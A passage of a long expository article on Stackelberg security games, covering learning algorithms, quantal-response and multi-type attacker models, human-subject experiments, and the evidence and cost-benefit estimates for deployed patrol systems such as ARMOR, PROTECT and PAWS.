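The average approaches that point only slowly, because it always includes the 100 days spent at target 3. On day 5,000 the defender still loses about 8.16. If it then tests the other side of the border, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender's loss falls to about 5.1. After that, the loss can fall by at most another 0.1.

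The same slowness determines the running time. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the leader only moves towards commitments that are better by at least εδ, where ε is the tolerance and δ is the radius of the approximate test. Moving the average in round t achieves about 1/t of that gain, so the payoff rises by about εδ/t. Over T rounds, these increases add up to about εδ × ln T. The total cannot exceed 1, so T is at most about e^(1/(εδ)).

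This is about 22,000 rounds, or 60 years of daily patrols, when εδ = 0.1, and about 485 million rounds when εδ = 0.05. The full bound also multiplies the exponential by a polynomial in the number of actions on each side and includes the rounds spent finding borders.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. In their construction, a chain of about 1/ε small regions leads to the only locally best commitment. The leader does not know the route, so it has to move its average close to one corner after another. The history grows by at least 17.5 percent for every two new corners, so the leader needs at least e^(C/ε) rounds for some constant C. This lower bound does not depend on the radius δ, so it does not exactly match the upper bound.

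### What is missing for security games

For several reasons, this algorithm cannot be combined with the result that every local Stackelberg equilibrium of a security game earns the global value.

The algorithm returns only approximate local equilibria, which can be very poor, and even an exact local equilibrium can fall short of the global value if the defender wastes coverage. Proving that the algorithm reaches the global value would therefore require a lower bound on how much coverage helps the defender, and a trimming stage like the one in CLINCH.

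The running time also depends on an assumption that most security games violate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues require the borders between regions to be in general position, meaning that no small group of them comes close to lining up. With one unit and four targets, guarding target 3 and guarding target 4 both leave targets 1 and 2 open, so the attacker's comparison between targets 1 and 2 is the same in both cases. That is enough to break the assumption. Small random changes to every entry of the attacker's payoff table would restore it, but his payoff would then no longer depend only on whether the attacked target is covered.

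Finally, the running time is polynomial in the leader's number of actions, and that number is far too large in most security games. The search would have to work with coverage vectors instead of assignments.

The lower bounds may not apply to security games either. In both constructions, the leader and the follower gain together when the leader plays the right action, whereas in a security game, covering the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

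The three-target example suggests that this difference matters. Suppose the attacker responds exactly to the average coverage, and each day the defender guards the target the attacker struck the day before. The attacker can always get at least 40/9, his minimax payoff, from some target. He therefore strikes target 1 only while its average coverage is at most 5/9, and target 2 only while its average coverage is at most 4/9.

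Neither target can then exceed its share by more than two days' worth of patrols, and since the shares add up to 1, neither can fall far below it. After 1,000 days the average coverage is within 0.3 percentage points of (5/9, 4/9, 0), and the defender has reached it without a map of regions or any knowledge of the attacker's payoffs. Another week or two at target 1 makes the attacker strictly prefer target 2. This argument assumes one unit that guards one target at a time, and nobody seems to have worked out how far it extends.

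A defender can get more than the global value from such an attacker. Brown and colleagues note that a leader can get more than its Stackelberg value against some learners by changing its strategy over time, but not against one with no swap regret. In the three-target example, a defender who has learned the payoffs can compute from the average where the attacker will strike next, guard that target and lose nothing. An attacker who was caught every day would presumably stop trusting the average. In general games, finding the best sequence of actions against a mean-based learner is NP-hard even for a leader who knows all the payoffs.

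## What changes when attackers err or differ from one another?

The best commitment in the three-target example, (5/9, 4/9, 0), holds the defender's loss to 5 only if the attacker compares the targets exactly. He expects 4.44 at targets 1 and 2 and 4 at target 3, so a real person could easily choose target 3. A defender can guard against near-best choices with a safety margin, but the margin does not account for how likely each mistake is.

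### Quantal response

The usual model of such mistakes is *quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. The attacker may strike any target, but he strikes better ones more often:

probability of attacking target t = e^(λ × payoff at t) ÷ (sum of e^(λ × payoff) over all targets)

The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the attacker favors targets with higher expected payoffs. At λ = 0 he is equally likely to choose any target, and as λ grows he comes closer to a perfect best response. The value of λ depends on the payoff scale, since multiplying all his payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten.

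With λ = 1 and coverage (5/9, 4/9, 0), the attacker strikes targets 1 and 2 with probability 0.38 each and target 3 with probability 0.24. The defender loses 8 if target 1 is attacked, 5 if target 2 is and 6 if target 3 is, so its average payoff is about −6.38 instead of −5.

This loss remains even as the attacker becomes more rational. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Best Response* that a quantal attacker splits an exact tie evenly however large λ is. In the example, the defender's payoff therefore approaches −6.5, the average of −8 and −5. To get close to −5, the defender must leave a small margin in favour of target 2, and that margin can shrink only as λ grows.

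The best commitment against an attacker with λ = 1 is about (0.628, 0.372, 0), and the defender loses 5.90 on average. Against a perfectly random attacker, the defender would guard target 1 every day and lose only 5 on average, the same as against a perfectly rational attacker. Rahman and colleagues find a similar pattern in a model of computer networks protected by decoys, where a moderately confused attacker does the most damage.

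A known weakness of the formula is that the ratio between the attack probabilities of two targets depends only on the payoffs at those two targets. If the defender lists the two doors of one terminal as separate targets, the model predicts up to twice as many attacks on that terminal, although the terminal itself has not changed.

### A smooth payoff that is not concave

Against a quantal attacker, the defender's payoff no longer jumps, because a small change in coverage only slightly changes the probability of each attack. At (5/9, 4/9, 0), moving one percentage point of coverage from target 2 to target 1 raises the payoff by about 0.13, so the slope is useful to the defender even at a tie.

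The defender's payoff is still not concave. If the unit divides its time between targets 1 and 2, raising coverage of target 1 from 0 to 0.2 gains the defender 3.7, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 4.3. If the payoff were concave, the second gain could not be larger than the first. Because it is not, a search that climbs from one starting point may end at a local optimum that is not the global one.

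Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) address this in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. Their algorithm, BRQR, runs a local search from 300 random starting points and keeps the best result.

Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, avoid the guesswork by replacing each coverage c with y = e^(−bc), where b is λ times the difference between the attacker's uncovered and covered payoffs. The defender's payoff is a ratio. Its denominator is the sum of the attack weights, which is linear in y, and its numerator is the sum of those weights times the defender's payoffs, which is concave in y.

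The algorithm GOSAQ guesses a payoff r and solves a convex problem to check whether any commitment achieves it. It then raises or lowers r, halving the range of possible payoffs each time, until that range is small enough.

The substitution also shows when false local optima cannot occur, although Yang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Suppose one commitment gives the defender expected utility r and another gives more. The numerator minus r times the denominator is zero at the first commitment and positive at the second. Since this difference is concave in y, it is positive at every point between them, so commitments arbitrarily close to the first also give more than r.

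The points in between are feasible under the same convexity and downward-closed conditions as for a perfect attacker, but wasted coverage is no longer a problem for the defender. In the decoy game, always guarding the decoy and target 2 was locally best. A quantal attacker with λ = 1 sometimes strikes the decoy anyway, and covering the decoy one percentage point less raises the defender's payoff by about 0.06.

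With λ = 10, the same change gains less than 0.0002, so a computer search may stop there before reaching a peak. This probably explains part of BRQR's poor performance in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Its results fell further behind GOSAQ's as the number of targets grew, and increasing the number of starting points from 20 to 100 helped very little, even when the units could guard any target.

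Local optima that are not the global optimum return when schedules are fixed. Suppose that, with the same four targets, a unit must cover both targets 1 and 2 or both targets 3 and 4. With λ = 10, the defender does best by sending the unit to targets 1 and 2 on about 23 percent of days, for a payoff of 9.18. Sending it there every day is also locally best, but gives a payoff of only −2. With λ = 1, the attacker's choices are so noisy that this second local optimum disappears.

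To handle schedules, Yang and colleagues wrote PASAQ, which approximates the curves in the problem with short straight segments and solves the approximation using whole-number variables. The error shrinks as the number of segments grows, and in their tests, using more than ten segments gave almost the same payoff as GOSAQ. PASAQ solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 possible assignments in under four minutes, and the US Coast Guard used it to plan patrols in Boston.

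Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, study an attacker who chooses a whole path through a network. The formula then sums over exponentially many paths, but they show how to compute its slope in polynomial time. They also identify a restricted version of the problem that is convex, so following the slope finds its best solution. Under mild conditions, that solution is within a known distance of the best one for the full problem.

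### Experiments with human players

To compare these models, researchers had people play the attacker in an online game based on Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight gates. The player sees the probability that each gate is guarded, the reward for attacking an unguarded gate and the penalty for attacking a guarded one, then picks a gate.

For their 2013 study, Yang and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first had 80 people play 35 games and estimated λ = 0.55 from their choices. Data from an earlier experiment gave an estimate of 0.76. New players then faced ten defender strategies in each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 people playing each game. These players received 50 cents, plus a cent for each point they won and minus a cent for each point they lost.

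The strategies based on quantal response earned the defender significantly more than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium in six of the seven sets. They beat a strategy that maximises the defender's worst case in all seven, and COBRA, the strongest earlier method, in five. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) designed COBRA in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* for attackers who may choose any target whose payoff to them is within a fixed amount of the best.

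COBRA's weakness was its fixed cutoff. In one game, an attacker at one gate stood to gain only 1 and lose 10, so COBRA gave that gate at most 5 percent coverage. About a tenth of the players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 on each unguarded attack there.

Quantal response was no better than perfect rationality at predicting the most popular gate. With λ = 0.76, two thirds of the players chose a gate other than the one it predicted, the same share as for the perfect-rationality prediction. But quantal response was much better at predicting how choices were spread over all eight gates, which a defender needs to know to allocate guards among them.

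### Planning without a model of behaviour

Soon afterwards, Pita, John and colleagues proposed an algorithm called MATCH in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012). MATCH limits how much the defender can lose from each attacker mistake, without trying to predict the mistakes. If the attacker gives up some amount by choosing a worse target, the defender's payoff can fall below its planned level by at most β times that amount.

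With β = 1 in the three-target example, MATCH chooses (0.622, 0.378, 0). The attacker should strike target 2, where his expected payoff is 4.98 and the defender's expected loss is 5.6. If he strikes target 1 by mistake, he gives up 1.2 and the defender loses 1.2 more. If he strikes target 3, he gives up 0.98 and the defender loses 0.4 more.

| Commitment | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Defender expects, perfect attacker | Defender expects, quantal attacker with λ = 1 |
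|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | (5/9, 4/9, 0) | −5 | −6.38 |
| Safety margin of 0.8 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | −5.4 | −5.97 |
| MATCH with β = 1 | (0.622, 0.378, 0) | −5.6 | −5.91 |
| Best against λ = 1 | (0.628, 0.372, 0) | −5.65 | −5.90 |

MATCH comes within 0.01 of the best commitment against the quantal attacker without using λ, and the simple safety margin also recovers most of the loss.

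Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against BRQR with 363 people who played 8,823 games. On 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and BRQR in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. The players' choices were inconsistent with the quantal prediction in 83 of the 100 sets.

They then took 15 of the games MATCH had won and fitted λ separately to each. The values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a λ learned in one game may be badly wrong in another. MATCH still won 8 of the 15 and drew the rest. This second test favoured MATCH because it used only games MATCH had already won, but the wide range of λ is a problem for any defender with little data.

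### What the players were looking at

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the quantal formula but replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum:

appeal of a target = −9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The model's weights on coverage, reward and penalty were fitted to the choices of 33 players in ten earlier games. Penalties are negative numbers, so a heavier penalty lowers a target's appeal. Ten percentage points of extra coverage put players off as much as a drop of about 2.7 points in the reward. Since the largest reward was 10, players seem to have looked mainly at the chance of being caught instead of calculating an average payoff. The model's predictions were consistent with the choices in 51 of 100 earlier games, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

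The SU-BRQR algorithm plans against this attacker. In the whole study, 547 participants played 11,102 games, and each comparison with MATCH used 22 sets of payoffs.

| Players and game | SU-BRQR significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Security intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
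| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They were closer to perfect rationality than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from it. SU-BRQR earned more against them than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium did in all 22 games, and the difference was significant in 19.

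Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the new formula for appeal and used it to choose β. Against this improved version, SU-BRQR won 5 games and lost 3. Much of SU-BRQR's original lead therefore came from better information about how people choose, which a robust method can also use.

None of these players risked more than a few dollars, and all of them saw the exact odds on a screen. The experiments are good evidence that people do not choose as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes, but much weaker evidence about which weights fit a smuggler or a terrorist.

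### Misjudged attackers

A defender who plans against a quantal attacker has to guess λ. Rahman and colleagues measured how a wrong guess affects the defender's payoff in their network model, which uses real software vulnerabilities and two sizes of network. For each of four games, they combined six assumed values of λ with six true ones. The quantal plan gave the defender a higher payoff than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium in all 144 cases.

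In one game with 16 targets, the gains were between 0.03 and 0.49 on a payoff of about −77. The two plans covered nearly the same targets in nearly the same proportions, and the difference came from five targets that the strong equilibrium left exactly tied. In another game, the defender's payoffs differed much more across the tied targets, and the payoff predicted by the strong equilibrium was about 17 points too high.

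They also tested a single quantal plan, made for λ = 2, on 18 attackers, most of whom did not follow the quantal formula with that value. It beat the strong equilibrium against 12, roughly tied against two, and lost by 0.12 to 0.24 against the other four, who mostly or always picked a single best target. The comparison favours the quantal plan because the strong equilibrium stayed exactly at its tie. In the three-target example, a safety margin of 0.8 recovers 0.41 of the 0.48 that a defender can gain by planning for the right λ.

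An attacker may also depart from the usual model because he dislikes risk. In Sinha (2026), *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, payoffs depend on conditions that nobody knows in advance, such as the weather. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and one target is worth 10 to a poacher in dry weather and nothing in rain, while another is worth 10 in rain and nothing in dry weather. A risk-neutral poacher is indifferent between them. A risk-averse poacher strictly prefers to choose by coin toss, because his average payoff is then 5 in either weather.

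The attacker may therefore do better by mixing targets than by attacking any single one, so solving one program per target no longer works. Sinha proves that finding even an approximately best commitment is NP-hard. A gradient-based method has an error bound, but only if the search reaches a global optimum. In games built from data on Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more places, and the best patrols changed too.

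### Several types of attacker

Quantal response describes one inconsistent attacker. A defender may instead face one of several possible attackers, who are each consistent but want different things. Researchers call these *types* and assume the defender knows how likely each type is but not which one will come.

Two attacker types are enough to create a local optimum that is not the global one, even in a game that otherwise meets every condition for avoiding this. Suppose a defender has one unit to guard two targets, and loses 3 if target 1 is attacked while uncovered or 1 if target 2 is. Half the attackers are thieves, who value the uncovered targets at 4 and 1, and half are saboteurs, who value them at 19 and 1. Everyone gets 0 if the attacked target is covered.

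| Share of days at target 1 | Thief strikes | Saboteur strikes | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | target 1 | target 1 | −0.9 |
| 0.8 | target 1, under the tie rule | target 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.81 | target 2 | target 1 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | target 2 | target 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.95 | target 2 | target 1, under the tie rule | −0.55 |
| 0.96 | target 2 | target 2 | −0.96 |

Guarding target 1 on 80 percent of days is locally best. More coverage there drives the thief to target 2, where the defender loses more, and less coverage exposes target 1 to both types of attacker. The defender does better than −0.6 only by guarding target 1 on more than 90 percent of days, and the best commitment is 95 percent.

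Against either type alone, any locally best patrol would also be the best overall, with 80 percent coverage against thieves and 95 percent against saboteurs. The earlier proof relied on moving towards the coverage that holds the attacker to his lowest payoff. Here that coverage differs between the two types, so a step that helps against the saboteur hurts against the thief.

The problem remains when attackers make small errors. If both types follow quantal response with λ = 20, the defender's payoff still has two peaks, about −0.65 near 80 percent and about −0.57 near 94 percent. The payoff against each type alone is a ratio with a single peak, but the average of two such ratios can have more than one.

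### Why many types make the best commitment hard to compute

The usual method solves one linear program for each target the attacker might strike. With several types of attacker, it solves one for every combination of targets they might strike. Two types and 100 targets require 10,000 programs, which is manageable, but twenty types and two targets require more than a million.

DOBSS handles several attacker types by putting all the combinations of their responses into one program with whole-number variables. This works well in small games, but the running time can still grow exponentially.

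A fast method for every case probably does not exist. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) contains a proof that computing the best commitment is NP-hard in a family of games that includes security games with several types. A simple construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Start with the puzzle of finding k people in a group of n who all know each other, which is NP-hard when k can grow along with n, and turn it into a security game:

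- Each person is a target, and the defender has k identical units that can each guard any one target. There is also a decoy, where an attack does no harm.
- For each pair of people who know each other, there is one type of attacker, and all types are equally likely. This type cares only about those two targets and the decoy. He gets 2 at either target if it is uncovered, 1 if it is covered, and 1 at the decoy if it is uncovered.
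- The defender loses 1 if the attacker strikes a person's target, and coverage reduces this loss only by a tiny amount.

A type goes to the decoy only if the defender guards both of its targets every day. With k units, the defender can fully guard k targets, so it wants the k that contain the most acquainted pairs. If k is ten, the defender can send 45 types to the decoy only if some ten people all know each other. Computing the best commitment would therefore show whether such a group exists.

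This kind of game is easy to solve when there is only one attacker type. With many types, the defender has to decide which to prioritize, and each choice affects the others.

If the attackers cannot observe the patrols, the problem may be easier to solve. *Catcher-Evader Games* includes an algorithm for computing a Nash equilibrium that performs well in experiments, although with several types of attacker a Nash strategy is generally not the best commitment. According to *Open problem* (2026), nobody has proved that an algorithm of this kind always runs in polynomial time. By contrast, in ordinary two-player games given as a full table of payoffs, the best commitment can be computed quickly, while a Nash equilibrium is thought to be hard to compute.

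## Where have these models directed real patrols, and what was measured?

Since 2007, police, air marshals, the US Coast Guard and wildlife rangers have planned patrols with software that solves security games. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California developed the six best-known systems with these agencies.

| System and first use | User | Target | Unit | Schedule |
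|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR, 2007 | Los Angeles airport police | an entry road or a terminal | a checkpoint or dog team | one target at a time |
| IRIS, 2009 | US Federal Air Marshal Service | an international flight | an air marshal | a tour of connecting flights |
| GUARDS, about 2011 | US Transportation Security Administration | an area of an airport | security officers | one activity in one area |
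| PROTECT, 2011 | US Coast Guard | a part of a port | a patrol boat | a route from the base and back |
| TRUSTS, 2012 | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department | a train trip without a ticket | a team of officers | a sequence of trains and stations |
| PAWS, 2014 | rangers in Africa and Asia | a square of parkland | a foot patrol | a walking route |

Most of the evidence that these systems work comes from the same models that produce the patrols. Only the fare checks and the wildlife patrols have had field trials with a comparison group, and the wildlife trials tested predictions of where poachers go, not the security game itself.

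### Checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) chooses where the LAX airport police set up vehicle checkpoints and which of the eight terminals the dog teams visit. Officers at its checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009, according to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010).

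*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) sorts the evidence for ARMOR by kind. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams sent to terminals uniformly at random. This gain depends on the attacker having the payoffs the model assumes.

The field evidence is much more limited. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven stops at the checkpoints. Assuming the average inspection rate up to then, that is about one in every 2,300 vehicles inspected. Taylor and colleagues call the finds encouraging but not conclusive. They have no figure for the period before ARMOR, and a driver with a gun in the car is not necessarily planning an attack.

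A before-and-after comparison would also have to separate the effects of several changes made at about the same time. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, kept it in one place all day, and rotated through locations in a fixed order. Afterwards they moved checkpoints during the day, and a larger budget let them run several at once. An attacker could have predicted the old rotation, so almost any random schedule would have been an improvement. The records are not enough to determine how much the game-theoretic weighting added.

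Taylor and colleagues also report favourable reviews by police leaders and Israeli transport security experts. Officers can override the software's schedules but had not done so. This suggests that the schedules contained no obvious mistakes, but it provides little evidence about their effect on attackers.

### Flights and airport screening

IRIS, short for Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling, assigns air marshals to international flights. Jain and colleagues describe it as a pilot programme, in limited use since October 2009. The marshals' assignments are secret, so outsiders cannot compare its schedules with earlier ones. Hijackings are also too rare for their number to reveal a change.

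The Transportation Security Administration wanted a broader system for airports, where its officers can carry out hundreds of different security activities. GUARDS chooses which activities to carry out and where, and the attacker in its model can look for an attack method that a given activity would not stop.

*Transitioned Projects*, an undated web page from CREATE, the research centre behind several of these systems, describes GUARDS as assisting "at over 400 United States airports". The developers' 2011 paper reports that they had delivered the software and that the agency was testing it at one undisclosed airport, with a national rollout to follow if the test went well. The figure of 400 therefore seems to describe the intended scale.

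### Coast Guard boats

PROTECT began planning Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston in 2011. A boat leaves its base, visits several parts of the port and returns within a time limit. The software chooses the route and what the crew does at each stop. It assumes that the attacker follows quantal response.

The developers compared patrol records from before and after the change. The old patrols followed a weekly pattern, with few visits on some days, and the new ones did not. The Coast Guard also had a team play attackers before and after it began using PROTECT, and the team judged that the new patrols deterred attacks better, although the number of patrols had not increased.

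This is more useful than a calculation inside the model because the team did not have to choose targets by the model's formula. It is still a judgement by the defender's colleagues, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of PROTECT from other changes at the port.

### Fare checks on trains

Riders on the Los Angeles Metro could often board without passing a gate, and sheriff's deputies checked tickets at random. In the game behind TRUSTS, each rider knows the chance of being inspected on his usual trip and decides whether to buy a ticket. With a fare of $1.50 and a fine of $100, a rider who cares only about money buys a ticket if that chance is above 1.5 percent.

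In early tests, deputies who stopped to write a ticket missed the next train on the schedule, which made the rest of the plan useless. A later version planned for interruptions and used a phone to tell the deputies where to go next.

In a controlled trial over 21 days in 2013, some patrols followed the game's schedule and others followed a uniformly random one. Those on the game's schedule caught more fare evaders in the same amount of time. Few other field tests of security games have had a comparison group.

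The number of evaders caught is an imperfect measure of a patrol's success, because a patrol that deterred everyone would catch nobody. The trial showed that the schedule sent deputies to places with many evaders, but it was too short to show whether more people bought tickets.

### Rangers and snares

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) plans foot patrols against poachers. Rangers first tried it in Uganda in 2014, but its routes were hard to walk because they ignored the terrain. The developers then added ridgelines and other features to the map, and by 2016 conservation groups were using it regularly in Southeast Asia.

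Poachers leave snares behind, so rangers can check a prediction within weeks. In a one-month test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, a model picked two rarely patrolled areas of nine square kilometres each. Rangers sent there found a poached elephant and several snares.

A longer trial in the same park compared areas where the model predicted many attacks with areas where it predicted few. For the same effort, rangers found far more signs of poaching in the areas with many predicted attacks. This is good evidence that the model can predict where poachers go. Testing whether randomised patrols based on those predictions reduce poaching would require comparing how many animals survive in parks with and without PAWS.

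### What the estimates of savings are based on

Several papers report the benefits in dollars. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, write that security games have saved the US government over $100 million, citing two studies from CREATE, the University of Southern California centre that sponsored ARMOR and PROTECT. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, list CREATE's estimates for three of the systems.

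| System | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |

IRIS accounts for almost 90 percent of the total. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), the first study that Kim and colleagues cite, estimates the net benefit of ten research products for the Coast Guard at about $385 million, with a range from $54 million to $877 million. Judging by the breakdown in Maya's *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (2019), which appears to cover the same ten products, two thirds of that comes from a model that forecasts coastal flooding. ARMOR and PROTECT contribute about $64 million, so the claim of more than $100 million depends on IRIS.

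According to Maya, the ARMOR estimate assumes that checkpoints and patrols needed four teams a year before ARMOR and two afterwards. That would save about $3.03 million a year in pay, or 95 percent of the estimated annual benefit of $3.18 million. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons make up the rest.

A sensitivity chart varies the share of overtime, the years of use and the value of a seizure, but not the halving of staff. It is also unclear whether the police ever made such a cut. Taylor and colleagues report more checkpoints after 2007. The saving is probably an estimate of what the airport would have paid for the same security without ARMOR.

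For IRIS, the estimate comes from *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), which covers airport patrols and air marshals. Nobody knows how much risk the marshals remove in total, so the study assumes that the agency was spending its money rationally. Under that assumption, a relative improvement in security has a value even if the absolute level is unknown. This is a reasonable way to put a rough value on a spending decision, but the result depends on the assumed improvement, and the study reports large uncertainty about risk reduction.

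Von Winterfeldt and colleagues found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects they studied. This result is less impressive because they did not choose the projects at random. Maya notes that the ten Coast Guard products were not representative of the funded research.

### Which systems are still running

Public documents do not seem to confirm that ARMOR, IRIS, GUARDS, PROTECT or TRUSTS was still planning patrols in 2025 or 2026. In slides, Maya counts the original ARMOR as in use from 2008 to 2013 and a commercial upgrade from 2014 to 2017. For PROTECT, Maya counts six years of past use and assumes four more.

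CREATE mentions several agencies that use versions of ARMOR, and a Coast Guard system against illegal fishing, but gives no dates. In 2026, Kim and colleagues supported their list of deployments with papers from 2008 to 2016. This doesn't prove that the agencies have stopped using the systems, since they have little reason to announce a renewal or a cancellation.

PAWS is the most likely of these models to be in use. Its developers have connected the part that predicts poaching risk to SMART, free software that many parks use to record their patrols. Rangers can use a map of the predicted risk without solving a game.

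### Do the real patrols meet the conditions?

Improving a patrol in small steps is guaranteed to reach the globally best value only under certain conditions. The simplest case is a game with interchangeable units that each guard one target, a single type of attacker, and payoffs that depend only on the coverage of the attacked target. Deployed systems meet these conditions to very different degrees.

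| System | Are the conditions met? |
|---|---|
| ARMOR | The patrols meet them, but the model has several types of attacker |
| IRIS | No, because a marshal has to fly the whole tour |
| GUARDS | Probably not, because an attacker can choose a method that the activity in an area does not stop |
| PROTECT | Partly, because a crew can skip a stop, but one boat covers several places |
| TRUSTS | No, because riders differ and one trip can cross several patrols |
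| PAWS | No, because a route covers many squares and many poachers act at once |

Airport checkpoints come closest to the case where a locally best patrol is the best one. Against a single type of attacker, the airport police could reach the best patrol by improving their schedule one checkpoint at a time, apart from the special cases with spare units. But ARMOR allows for several types, and with even two, a locally best patrol may not be the best one.

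This did not matter for ARMOR, because its algorithm, DOBSS, finds the global optimum. IRIS and PROTECT also search globally, at least approximately. The conditions matter more to an agency that has no model and adjusts its patrols by trial and error. Fare inspectors and rangers are the most likely to adjust this way, since they see the results every week. A second peak is also hardest to rule out in their games.

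### When several agencies guard the same place

At major ports such as New York's, the Coast Guard and local police schedule their boats independently. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues study how much this weakens protection when the agencies have the same goals.

The three-target example shows the problem. Suppose two agencies with one unit each guard the three targets together, and both suffer the same losses.

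| How the agencies plan | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Attacker strikes | Defenders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One schedule for both units | (0.79, 0.74, 0.47) | target 2 | −2.37 |
| Agreed odds, separate draws | (0.78, 0.72, 0.44) | target 2 | −2.52 |
| The second plans around the first | (0.71, 0.64, 0.29) | target 2 | −3.21 |
| Each plans as if it were alone | (0.80, 0.69, 0) | target 3 | −6 |

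In the last row, both agencies use (5/9, 4/9, 0), the best commitment for one unit. Together they protect targets 1 and 2 so well that the attacker goes to target 3, which nobody guards. The loss is 6, compared with 5 if the second agency had not patrolled.

Agencies that draw their patrols separately lose little if they agree on the probabilities. In the second row, one agency divides its time between targets 1 and 3 and the other between targets 2 and 3, so they can overlap only at target 3. Jiang and colleagues prove that when all targets are identical, scheduling the units together improves the defenders' payoff by a factor of at most 1.58 over the best separate draws. When targets differ, that factor has no upper limit.

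Agencies that commit one after another can do much worse than agencies that plan together, even when all the targets are identical. Suppose there are eight targets in two groups of four, and two boats, each assigned to one group. On each trip, a boat can cover either its whole group or any single target in the other group. Together the boats could cover all eight targets every day. But a first crew that plans as if it were alone divides its time equally among its five possible trips, which covers each target 20 percent of the time. If the second crew does the same, no target is covered more than 40 percent of the time.

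Jiang and colleagues also simulated two boats on a map of Boston's port, with random target values. When all the values came from the same range, one joint schedule was at most 4 percent better on average than separate draws with agreed odds. When the targets between the two bases were much more attractive to the attacker, it was up to 43 percent better. It was also more than three times as good as having the boats commit in turn in the worse order. Because the target values were invented, the simulation shows that poor coordination can make patrols considerably less effective, but it doesn't measure the effect in Boston.

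Agencies may also disagree about which targets matter. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, give the example of countries that patrol the same waters against illegal fishing. In their model, each agency can guard any target but has its own payoffs.

The rule that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour has no clear meaning when there are several defenders, so Gan and colleagues assume that each defender expects the attacker to break ties against it. An exact equilibrium may then not exist, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

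If every agency prefers every attack to fail, then for any amount above zero, however small, there is a set of patrols from which no agency can gain more than that amount by changing its own. A computer can efficiently find the limit of these patrols as the amount shrinks to zero, and the agencies' combined coverage in that limit is conservative. Such patrols may not exist if an agency wants an attack on some target to succeed.

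### Drones and AI systems

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* applies the same idea to a defence that moves during the attack. In its model, the city is a network of places. Attack drones with limited battery and payload fly along it and can strike several times, while defending drones try to meet them. The defender commits to a randomised plan for moving its drones, and the attacker chooses flight paths and targets without knowing where those drones are. After an attack drone's first strike, the defender can track it and redirect the defending drones.

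A successful strike here also leads to later ones, so one coverage number per target is not enough. The algorithm, S2D2, divides the city into neighbourhoods, solves a game between one attacking and one defending drone in each, and then decides how to distribute the defending drones among the neighbourhoods. Under certain conditions on the map, the result is close to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

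In computer experiments on maps of 80 cities, the largest with more than 200,000 places, S2D2 protected the cities better than a greedy method based on earlier work. Experts supplied the target values for six cities, and the values for the rest were generated at random. Small changes to these values led to proportional changes in the defender's payoff. The model assumes that the defender knows how many drones are coming and how far they can fly.

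Kim and colleagues propose using security games to allocate scarce checks on AI systems. An auditor would be the defender, and the targets would be the places where something could go wrong. They suggest three uses: rechecking the human feedback that developers train models on, dividing reviewers among fields such as coding and medicine, and choosing which model should handle which task. The attacker could be someone who corrupts the data, or the worst possible failure. The paper contains no experiment, and it lists serious obstacles. Payoffs are hard to estimate, there is no fixed list of possible failures to use as targets, and both models and attackers keep changing.

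### Guessed payoffs and attacks that never happen

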